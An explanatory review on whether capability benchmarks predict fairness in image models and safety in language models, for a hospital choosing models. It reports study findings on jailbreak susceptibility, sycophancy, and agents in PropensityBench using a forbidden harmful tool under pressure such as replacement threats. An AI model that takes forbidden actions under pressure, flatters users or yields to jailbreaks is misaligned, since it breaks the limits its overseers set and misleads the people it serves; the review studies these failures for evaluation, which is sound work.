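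| Pretraining | Animal label, worst-affected group | Person label, lowest group | Person label, highest group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 6.0% | 17.5% | 37.4% | 19.9 |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 0.3% | 32.2% | 58.7% | 26.5 |
| SwAV, Instagram | 0.7% | 40.0% | 78.7% | 38.7 |
| The same, ten billion weights | 0.2% | 57.2% | 93.0% | 35.8 |

Ranking the four networks by fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the person-label rate for their worst-served group (ρ = 1). However, the higher-ranked networks tended to have larger gaps between groups (ρ = −0.8, with the smallest gap ranked first). They recognised people more often in every group, but the rate rose more for women than for men. From the lowest-ranked network to the highest, it rose by 56 points for darker-skinned women, who already received the most person labels, and by 69 points for lighter-skinned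 women, compared with 28 points for darker-skinned men and 42 for lighter-skinned men.

That gap may be less worrying than it looks. The largest network gave labels such as "beard" to 65% to 73% of the men and 20% to 28% of the women, which may have left too little confidence for the label "face". Some groups are also tiny. The smaller Instagram network gave animal labels to 3.2% of people over 70, which is two photographs out of 62.

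### Separating method, data and size

The first two rows of each table differ only in training method. SwAV gave far fewer animal labels than the supervised network but more person labels, so it wasn't simply more cautious. However, its gender gap in the face search was 6.6 points wider.

Even that second result depends on how many matches are counted. In *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022) ran the same search but counted matches among the 10 or 50 most similar faces instead of only the first. This gave a gap of about 25 points for the supervised network and 20 for SwAV, reversing their order. So there is good evidence that the training method affected harmful labels on these faces, but not that it affected the gender gap in a consistent direction.

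The effect of the data on the gender gap is clearer. In *Fairness Indicators*, a self-supervised network trained on a million Instagram photographs did about as well in the face search as one trained on ImageNet, which has about as many. Performance rose sharply with 32 million photographs and changed little beyond that, even with a billion. A network of the same design that learned to predict hashtags for 3.6 billion Instagram photographs had a gender gap of 11 points. Since Instagram training narrowed the gap with and without hashtags, the improvement probably comes more from the amount of data than from self-supervision.

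More data of this kind did not help on every collection. On a second one, which shows people in everyday scenes, both Instagram-trained networks were among those that gave the largest number of harmful labels. SwAV trained on ImageNet gave the fewest, followed by the supervised network.

The effect of model size depended on the training method. Among supervised networks, larger ones tended to give more harmful labels in every group. The largest supervised network scores 80.6% on ImageNet under linear evaluation, several points above a typical supervised ResNet-50, so in this family the higher-ranked network gave more harmful labels. Among self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet, larger ones gave as many harmful labels or fewer, so the supervised trend does not hold for SwAV.

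### Household objects around the world

DollarStreet contains photographs of everyday objects from 289 homes in 54 countries. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to name the objects and counted a response as right if the correct name was among the top five guesses. The supervised network scored 48.3% on low-income homes and 77.9% on high-income ones. The Instagram network of the same size scored 59.5% and 86.0%.

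The paper emphasises that accuracy rose by 23% in relative terms for poor homes and only 10% for rich ones. In percentage points the gains were 11.2 and 8.1, so the gap between them narrowed slightly, from 29.6 to 26.5. But the Instagram network eliminated 37% of the errors on rich homes and only 22% of those on poor ones. All three comparisons are correct, but only the first two support a claim that the Instagram network is fairer.

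This comparison changes both the training method and the data. *Fairness Indicators* also includes SwAV trained on ImageNet, which also beat the supervised network in every region and income group. The method therefore seems to help here even without the variety of Instagram data.

A study of many more models suggests the opposite. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models, including supervised, self-supervised and caption-trained ones. On DollarStreet, models with higher ImageNet accuracy had larger accuracy gaps between Europe and Africa. Accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, and the gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best.

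Part of that widening may be arithmetic, because a model that recognises almost nothing can't have a large gap. If the odds of a right answer are always 2.1 times as high for European homes, a model that scores 10% on Europe will score about 5% on Africa, and one that scores 30% on Europe will score about 17%. The gap grows from 5 points to 13 even though the relative odds stay the same. DollarStreet accuracy was low enough for this to matter, since one of the study's vision transformers averaged 23.5%. Even if arithmetic explains part of the wider gap, it still affects people in the region where the model is less accurate.

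Higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict a smaller gap on GeoDE, another worldwide collection of household objects. DINOv2, a self-supervised model of moderate size, had the smallest GeoDE gap in the panel, at 2.5 points. Its makers had selected its training images carefully, and Richards and colleagues credit that selection, rather than the absence of labels, for the small gap.

In their most useful experiment for the hospital, they retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet's training images. Accuracy on the test images rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the largest gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. The gap on GeoDE, which they had not used for retraining, fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. The hospital will train a last layer anyway, so including enough patients from every group in the training data may do more for fairness than choosing the better-ranked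 network.

### Human-like associations without labels

Features learned without labels can still contain social bias. Steed and Caliskan tested SimCLR-v2 and iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel, after both were trained on ImageNet without its labels. Both models associated men with careers and women with family, with effect sizes of 0.74 and 0.62. SimCLR-v2 also associated white people with tools and Black people with weapons (effect size 1.38). On 8 of 15 tests, at least one of the models showed a significant association that psychologists have also found in people. Testing two models is not enough to tell whether bias rises with rank, and the study included no supervised model for comparison.

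Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, ran 39 association tests on 12 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, 11 of them self-supervised and one supervised. Three of the networks had similar ImageNet accuracy but very different numbers of significant associations at a strict threshold of 0.01. The one trained to recognise rotations scored 55.0% and had none. ODC, a clustering method, scored 57.7% and had two. NPID, a contrastive method, scored 56.6% and had at least eight.

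Sirotkin and colleagues conclude that the number of biases depends on the type of training and is not directly linked to accuracy. The supervised network had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 74.1%, but fewer biases than BYOL or MoCo. A network trained to predict the relative position of image patches scored 49.3% and had among the most biases.

Accuracy is hard to rule out as an explanation, though. The five contrastive networks in their main comparison average 64.7% on ImageNet, and the five others average 52.8%. The contrastive networks show more associations but are also more accurate, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of contrastive training from the effect of accuracy.

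The test also has a serious weakness. Sirotkin and colleagues found many "biases" in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. When they scrambled the pixels in the photographs of the groups, 11 of 13 such associations remained. Brightness is a likely reason, since the pictures that represent pleasant things and the photographs of people with light skin both tend to be brighter. Some apparent racial associations in trained networks may have the same cause.

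*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) found fewer significant associations in vision transformers trained to match altered copies of an image than in those trained to reconstruct or predict pixels. The difference in strength is modest, with an absolute effect size, averaged over the 15 published tests, of 0.62 for the first kind and 0.73 for the second.

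Averages also don't show the direction of a bias. BEiT and the masked autoencoder both learn by filling in hidden patches, and Brinkmann and colleagues list them as trained on the same images. Yet their associations ran in opposite directions on the test that pairs European and African Americans with pleasant and unpleasant pictures, where BEiT scored +1.28 and the masked autoencoder scored −0.81.

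The study includes no supervised models. It reports accuracy for only three of its models, and on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. Of these three, MoCo was the most accurate, at 95.1%, and had the strongest association between gender and careers, with an effect size of 1.41. BEiT scored 87.5% with an effect size of 0.65, and the masked autoencoder scored 89.6% with an effect size of 0.59.

### Longer training and newer models

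A single network can become more accurate and less fair as it trains. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a ResNet-18 trained on unlabelled celebrity photographs. At intervals, the researchers used a linear classifier to predict whether people had rated each face as attractive, and measured how much its error rates differed between men and women. Between passes 75 and 200 over the data, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.8% and the difference in error rates grew from 7.3% to 31.7%. This is one small network and an unusually subjective task, but the architecture, data and method stayed the same, and choosing the most accurate version would have meant choosing a much less fair one.

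*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch on seven datasets. Pretraining usually raised overall performance and helped disadvantaged groups, but it did not consistently narrow the gap between groups. Results for the person labels were similar.

Neither study compares training methods. No study appears to have compared the fairness of self-supervised, supervised and caption-trained models as recent as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 using the same architecture and images.

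The hospital will have to compare its two networks on many of its own patients. If a network is right for 80% of 50 patients with dark skin, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. To distinguish a five-point gap between two groups from chance, the hospital would need roughly 500 patients in each.

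## Do capability scores predict the safety scores of language models?

The hospital may also want a language model to answer patients' messages. Leaderboards would show which models do best on medical exam questions, but the hospital also needs a model that corrects a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis and refuses to help someone misuse a drug.

Researchers have compared how language models rank on capability benchmarks and on safety tests. The relationship between the two rankings depends heavily on the safety test. More capable models tend to do better on tests of moral knowledge, for example, but worse on tests of whether they flatter the user.

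### One score from many benchmarks

No single language test has the standing that ImageNet had for images, so researchers combine several. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense, including MMLU. They first standardised the scores, so that a hard test and an easy one would be on the same scale. If model *i* scores *x*ᵢⱼ on benchmark *j*, its standardised score is

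*z*ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢⱼ − meanⱼ) / standard deviationⱼ,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of all the models in the panel. The next step is to find the first principal component. This is the set of weights *w*ⱼ, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum

capabilities scoreᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ

varies most from model to model. Calculating this sum for a model is called projecting it onto the component.

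If all 12 benchmarks had the same weight, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score √12, or about 3.5. The highest-scoring chat model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, and the lowest, a Qwen-1.5 model with half a billion parameters, scored −7.56. Zero is the panel's average, so the scores are meaningful only within the panel.

A single capability score is a fair summary only if results on the benchmarks mostly agree. When every pair of *b* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first principal component captures a share [1 + (*b* − 1)*r*]/*b* of the variance. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675 for the chat models, so the formula gives 70% for 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues report 70.8% for chat models and 78.3% for base models.

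Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found similar correlations among newer benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI notes that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, because a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test. The correlations are probably lower among this year's leading models.

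### Base and chat models in 2024

Ren and colleagues correlated the capabilities score with many safety tests, separately for 27 base models and 26 chat models. The models had between half a billion and 180 billion weights, and even the best of them, such as Llama-3 70B, are far less capable than the best models of 2026. The results therefore describe an older generation of models, but no later study has compared base and chat models on so many tests.

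In this selection, every test is scored so that higher is safer. A positive correlation means that more capable models were safer.

| Test | What counts as safe | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral questions as people do | 0.703 | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Picking the truth over a common misconception | 0.697 | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a judge model rates highly | 0.642 | 0.787 |
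| Discrim-Eval | Deciding alike for different groups | 0.141 | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | −0.316 | 0.285 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes | 0.308 | −0.373 |
| Jailbreaks, GCG | Resisting machine-made strings of characters | −0.615 | −0.284 |
| Jailbreaks, human | Resisting tricks that people wrote | −0.792 | −0.314 |
| Jailbreaks, TAP | Resisting tricks that a model wrote | −0.787 | −0.428 |
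| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.656 | −0.668 |
| Chemical hazards | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.908 | −0.811 |
| Cyber hazards | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.884 | −0.860 |
| Biological hazards | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.925 | −0.875 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. The three jailbreak tests reuse attacks developed on other models, and a model's score is the share of attacks that fail. The hazard tests are multiple-choice exams on which more correct answers give a lower score, so their strong negative correlations with capability are unsurprising.

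With 26 models, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.39 in either direction. The chat results for the three bias tests and two of the three jailbreak tests are within that range, so they are compatible with either no relation or a moderate one.

Many of the chat models are post-trained versions of base models in the same study, so comparing the two columns gives some idea of how post-training changes what capability rank predicts. The clearest difference is in jailbreaks. More capable base models were much easier to jailbreak, but this trend was weak among chat models. Harmful requests without a jailbreak showed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.655 for base models and −0.182 for chat models.

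A likely reason is that an attack succeeds only if the model both goes along with the request and is able to carry it out:

success rate = chance of complying × chance of being able to help.

An attack succeeds when a model complies with a harmful request and is able to help with it. Base models have no training in refusal, so they all comply at high rates, and their safety ranking depends mostly on ability. A weak model looks safe because its instructions for making a weapon are nonsense. Post-training lowers compliance by different amounts in different models, which weakens the link between capability and attack success but doesn't necessarily reverse it. Suppose a weak chat model complies with 50% of harmful requests and can help with 20% of those, while a strong one complies with 20% and can help with 90%. The strong model refuses more often, but attacks on it succeed 18% of the time,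 against 10% for the weak one.

The effect of post-training on the correlation between capability and safety scores varied by test. On a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the correlation rose from −0.196 for base models to 0.404 for chat models. On a test of whether models suggest secure code, it fell from −0.489 to −0.858, so more capable chat models tended to suggest insecure code more often.

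The sycophancy correlation is almost the same in both groups, which suggests that learning from human preferences is not its main cause. A base model that predicts text well may be better at working out what someone with the user's stated opinions would say next.

### Knowledge and disposition

The safety tests with the highest positive correlations with capability scores mostly have an answer key. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong, and TruthfulQA tests whether it can pick a true statement from a list. A model that reads better and knows more will do better on both, just as it will on MMLU. Sycophancy and jailbreak tests measure how a model tends to behave, which post-training can change separately from capability.

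Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensity, but warn readers not to rely on it without measuring the correlation, and their own results support the warning. On HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up content, the correlation for chat models is 0.89 in dialogues but only 0.18 in question answering, although both parts test recognition. On TruthfulQA, the correlation drops from 0.81 to 0.33 when models write their own answers and a judge scores only whether they are true. It rises to 0.73 when the answers must also be informative. Capability seems to matter more when the score penalises truthful but uninformative answers, such as "I have no comment".

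A disposition can also be closely related to capability. Ren and colleagues list sycophancy among the tests with low correlations because its correlation with capabilities is negative, but a correlation of −0.67 predicts the order of the models as well as +0.67 would. If one of these chat models has a higher capabilities score than another, it is usually more sycophantic too.

The name of the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) can mislead, because half of its questions mostly test reading. The benchmark asks about people from different social groups, such as which of two people was bad with technology. The text contains the answer to those reading questions but not to the other, ambiguous half, where a biased model relies on a stereotype to answer. Among chat models, capability has a correlation of −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous half and 0.77 with scores on the reading half.

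*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* confirmed this in 2026 with 53 newer instruction-tuned models. Their ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. The paper also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report for recent commercial models. A developer could therefore improve its published bias score by improving its model's reading comprehension.

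Ren and colleagues call this kind of misrepresentation "safetywashing", which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They estimate that about half of the safety tests they examined could be used this way. But a test that correlates highly with capability can still measure something about safety. If a more capable model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users are better off. In the conference version of the paper, Ren and colleagues describe a strong positive correlation as good news when the test measures something worthwhile, because the problem may then shrink as models improve. The right reading depends on whether the test resembles the situations where the model could do harm, and the correlation can't show that.

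The two versions of the paper also report correlations of opposite sign for MACHIAVELLI, one of the best-known tests of disposition, which puts models in text adventure games and counts how often they seek power or behave unethically. The conference version, with 22 chat models, reports correlations from 0.46 to 0.55 and concludes that power-seeking declines with capability. The version with 26 chat models reports −0.46 to −0.53. The sizes are so similar that a change in the direction of scoring seems more likely than a real reversal. Until someone settles which direction is correct, these results shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

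The correlation for the ambiguous half of BBQ also changed sign, from 0.29 in the conference version to −0.37. The correlation for base models hardly changed, so a change in the scoring is a less obvious explanation. The bias results for chat models may be unstable.

### Agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) separated knowledge from disposition more directly. It tested 12 models as agents in 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources). In each scenario, the model had a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which could supposedly finish the task. The instructions forbade using the harmful tool and described the damage it would cause.

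The safe tool always returned an error. The model then received up to 12 messages that increased the pressure on it, for example by mentioning a deadline, financial losses or plans to replace it. Each scenario came in six versions with different kinds of pressure. A model failed if it used the harmful tool at any point, and it could pass by giving up on the job.

The table shows how often each model failed. In the last column, the harmful tool has an innocent-sounding name but the same function and warnings.

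| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, innocent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
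| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the answer was no in more than 99% of cases on average. A test of knowledge of the rules would therefore have given all 12 models nearly full marks, even though their failure rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% to 79.0%.

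Sehwag and colleagues measured capability with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The Pearson correlation between rating and safety was about 0.10, but the paper also describes this as the correlation with unsafe choices, so its sign is unclear. They conclude that capability and propensity are largely decoupled, but with only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The study does show that a highly rated model can be very unsafe under pressure, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was, despite being among the strongest models of its time.

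Models from the same developer don't follow one pattern either. OpenAI's o3 failed much less often than the older GPT-4o, and the larger Llama failed less often than the smaller one. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed more often than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study includes at most four models from any developer, so these differences only illustrate how the direction might vary.

Even the results of a safety test can be a mediocre predictor of results on another version of the same test. The rank correlation between failure rates with and without pressure, calculated from the table, is 0.64. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the third-safest model without pressure and the second-worst with it. A capability benchmark has less in common with the pressure test than the version without pressure does, so it would be surprising if the benchmark predicted the pressure test's results better.

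The scenarios are artificial in that the safe tool never works, so a model can finish the job only by breaking the rules. A real workplace would usually offer a third option, such as asking a colleague. The failure rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### More than one kind of safety

If safety benchmarks agreed with one another as closely as capability benchmarks do, a capability score would have a single overall level of safety to predict. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eight safety benchmarks and 192 chat models from many developers.

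Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each test-taker while allowing for differences between questions. In the version they used, the chance that a model gives the safe response to a question is

P(safe) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))],

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. For a question with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, a model with θ = 0 responds safely half the time and one with θ = 1 about 88% of the time. "Ability" here means a tendency to give whatever response the test rewards, including a refusal.

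This gave every model one ability score per benchmark. The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to find how few underlying traits could account for the correlations between the eight scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two factors 69% and three 77%. By comparison, one component explained 70.8% of the variance in the 2024 chat models' capability benchmark scores, although the methods and models differ.

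The first factor is called refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, a similar test, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that refuses everything would come first on HarmBench and last on OR-Bench-Hard, so the average of the two is a poor measure of how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

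The second factor, truthfulness, was almost uncorrelated with the first, refusal strictness (r = 0.01). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not include a capability score, but this result limits how well any such score could predict both factors. If two traits are uncorrelated, the squares of a third variable's correlations with them can't add up to more than 1. A capability score that correlated with truthfulness at 0.81, the figure for TruthfulQA in 2024, could therefore correlate with refusal strictness at no more than √(1 − 0.81²) = 0.59, in either direction.

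The evidence for a third factor is weaker. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call it contextual harm and admit that they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. The factor rests mainly on AdvBench and a set of health questions, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by simple text matching, so the scoring method may account for part of their agreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that tests with a similar design sometimes agree more than tests of the same concept. It also found that tests meant to measure the same safety concept often rank models quite differently, so a correlation between capability and "bias" or "refusal" can depend on the choice of test.

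### Advice that sounds better than it is

Some of the newest evidence is about advice, which is closest to what the hospital wants from a language model. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 messages from people whose circumstances rule out the usual advice. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. She couldn't get an emergency visa, though suggesting one would sound helpful. The messages only hint at such constraints, so the model has to infer them.

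Another language model scored answers from 15 models on a scale from 1 to 5. The study's "capability" score measures how feasible the advice is for the person it is meant for, not performance on a general benchmark. The harm score averages the scores for physical and social harm, and higher numbers mean safer advice.

| Model | Feasibility | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.17 | 3.08 |
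| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.63 | 2.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.63 | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.11 | 3.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.02 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.92 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.75 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.97 | 2.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.57 | 1.95 |

Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow capability. In their results, Claude Opus 4.8 gave much more feasible advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but scored 0.09 lower on harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on feasibility but only 0.11 higher on safety.

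Over all 15 models, though, the two scores have a high rank correlation (0.87, calculated from the published results). It falls to 0.68 without the four weakest models and to 0.16 among the eight with the most feasible advice. The hospital could therefore use feasibility to rule out the worst models on this test, but it would be almost no help in finding which of the better ones gives the safest advice. Some of the overall correlation may also arise because one judge gave both scores to the same answers.

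OpenAI's models are an exception to the pattern within families. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, the harm score rose by about half a point. Most of the gain was in physical harm, from 2.73 to 3.48. The score for social harm, such as punishment by the person's family or employer, rose only from 2.45 to 2.68.

Models with higher overall scores also sounded more caring, but they were not correspondingly safer. The gap between a model's tone and harm scores correlated with its overall score at 0.96. Some of this correlation is automatic because tone is part of the overall score, but the gap itself is large. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.76 for tone and 3.08 for harm, so a patient who judged its advice by tone would trust it too much.

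### Where more capable models look safer

In other results from 2026, the more capable models did better on safety. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages, for 100 combinations of model and language. Combinations that scored higher on a multilingual version of MMLU tended to have fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). In English, the models averaged 89.2% on MMLU, and attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time. In German, the figures were 86.2% and 43.9%.

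This correlation is moderate and covers many more data points than the 12 models under pressure, but the 100 combinations are not independent. The researchers removed each model's average and each language's average from the scores to test whether a model resists attacks unusually well in the languages where it is unusually capable. The remaining correlation was only −0.03.

The original relation must therefore come from differences between whole models, between languages, or both. Only a difference between models would help a buyer choose one, because a more capable model might then be safer in every language. Differences between languages may have causes other than capability. For example, the models scored higher on MMLU in Spanish than in German, but attacks in Spanish succeeded more often, at 48.3%. The test's attacks also vary by country, so it is hard to separate the effect of a language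 from that of the local topics.

The same study measured cultural sensitivity, where knowledge of a place matters more. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.84, which fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed the averages. The remaining correlation fits the contrast between knowledge and disposition, although most of the relation disappeared even here.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) gives a reason to expect some capability gains to improve safety. It compared how often attacks succeeded on 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion weights. The three safest, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, were all reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The paper attributes this result to reasoning and self-reflection. Reasoning first gives a model a chance to notice that an innocent-sounding request has a harmful purpose, and it also raises the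 model's scores in mathematics.

If that explanation is right, models that gain capability by learning to reason may become safer in a way that larger models without reasoning do not. But the three models also differ from the others in their developers and safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The same study found that post-training and distillation, which developers use to improve capability, can make models less safe. The researchers recommend making safety an explicit goal at both stages.

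The two GPT-OSS models were also among the worst in the study of advice, ranking 13th and 14th of 15 on harm. Although they resist attacks well, they are bad at identifying ordinary advice that could get someone arrested. A hospital worried about patients misusing the model might choose one of them, but it should choose neither if it is worried about patients following the model's advice.

*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, found a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability, so the more capable models tended to be less safe. It covers only nine models, which is too few to rule out a positive relation. Correlations from so few models can easily mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between MMLU and one agent-safety score fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. Differences in ELBench's general score come mostly from competition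 mathematics, because the models scored similarly on the easier parts. General models from Chinese developers scored highest on safety, and the three American models were all in the bottom four, so the correlation may reflect who trained the models and which standards the test applies.

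## Why models with the same score can behave differently

A SwAV network and a supervised one can classify almost the same share of photographs correctly, yet differ in calibration and in how often they apply harmful labels to people. Highly rated language models can differ even more in how they behave under pressure. One reason is that a benchmark score is a single number that many different models can reach.

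### Many models, one score

Let *F* be the set of all models that one network design could become, with one model for each setting of its weights. Let *R*(*f*) be the error of model *f* on data like its training data, which is roughly what a benchmark estimates, and let *R*\* be the lowest error that any model in *F* can reach. The models that come within a small margin ε of the best form the set

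*F*\* = {*f* in *F* : *R*(*f*) ≤ *R*\* + ε}.

The benchmark can't usefully distinguish between the models in *F*\*. Let *S*(*f*) be some other behaviour, such as the error on photographs from a new camera. A good benchmark score is enough to predict *S* if it is nearly the same for every model in *F*\*, but if *S* varies widely within *F*\*, its value depends on the details of training and can't be predicted from the score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models with equally good results on held-out data.

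An invented example shows how training selects one of these models. Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma from two cues, the appearance of the lesion (*x*₁) and a mark that one clinic's camera leaves on the image (*x*₂). Each cue is +1 or −1. The right answer *y* is +1 for melanoma and −1 for a harmless mole, and the model outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. In the training photographs, both cues always equal *y*, so the squared error is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², which is zero for any two weights that add up to 1.

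Because the cues always agree, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for a melanoma, familiar camera | Output when the mark is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
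| 0 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | −0.8 |

All three models get a perfect score on the familiar camera. When a new camera reverses the mark, one model still classifies correctly, one favours neither diagnosis, and one classifies every melanoma as harmless. Adding some training photographs in which the cues conflict would solve the problem, because only the weights 1 and 0 would then give zero error.

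In a real network, pretraining supplies the starting weights. A network pretrained contrastively may start with less information about colour, or with features that are more evenly spread and survive damage better. The loss function, the optimiser and the alterations made to the training images can also affect which part of *F*\* training reaches.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data favours the wrong cue. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink with which doctors had marked lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the most accurate model on such data has to use it. Every high-scoring model would then share the fault, so choosing a different one wouldn't help. With underspecification, only some of the high-scoring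 models are faulty.

To find out which problem they faced, the researchers trained the same pipeline repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed, which can determine a network's initial weights. They checked that the resulting models did equally well on ordinary held-out data, then gave them stress tests. Some tests compared accuracy across groups, some used data that came from a different source or had been deliberately corrupted, and some altered a single input to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't. The models' results diverged in every application the researchers examined, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and the differences affected both robustness and fairness. The training data therefore couldn't be the whole problem, because then all the models would have deteriorated in the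 same way.

A random seed is a much smaller change than a new training method, so replacing labels with clusters could easily alter behaviour at least as much. But the finding also weakens many comparisons between methods, because most of the image studies compare only one released network per method. If SwAV beats the supervised network on a fairness test by less than the gap between two SwAV runs with different seeds, the result doesn't show that either method is fairer.

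How much underspecification matters depends on the behaviour. A model's accuracy on ImageNet almost fully predicts its accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but equally accurate models trained on the Camelyon17 cancer images differed widely in accuracy on images from a new hospital.

### Image models with matching ImageNet scores

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared four image models of similar size: two vision transformers (ViTs) and two ConvNeXts. ConvNeXt is a modern design that, like ResNet, uses convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. One model of each design was trained on labelled images, and the other was trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with their captions.

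Both supervised models scored 85.5% on ImageNet, and the CLIP models scored 67.0% (ViT) and 66.3% (ConvNeXt). The scores are similar within each training method but not between methods. The CLIP scores are also zero-shot, meaning the models matched photographs to category names without training on ImageNet's labels, while the supervised models had trained on those labels.

The supervised pair is the better test of how models with the same score can differ. ConvNeXt was better calibrated than the ViT and transferred better to a collection of 19 other datasets under linear evaluation. It also did better on almost every kind of variation in a set of computer-generated images. The ViT relied more on shape, which Vishniakov and colleagues measured with images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal any of these differences. However,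 the two models differ in design and somewhat in training recipe, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

The comparison between training methods has an 18-point accuracy gap and also a difference in data, since the supervised models pretrained on ImageNet-21K and the CLIP models on 400 million captioned web images. It can still show whether other properties follow the ImageNet order, and several do not:

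| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Supervised models better, on both ordinary images and artistic renditions |
| Accuracy on altered or difficult images | Supervised models better on most tests, CLIP better on renditions and sketches |
| Transfer to 19 datasets | CLIP better, with the supervised ConvNeXt close behind |
| Reliance on shape over texture | CLIP higher |
| Errors on difficult kinds of image, relative to overall errors | CLIP lower |

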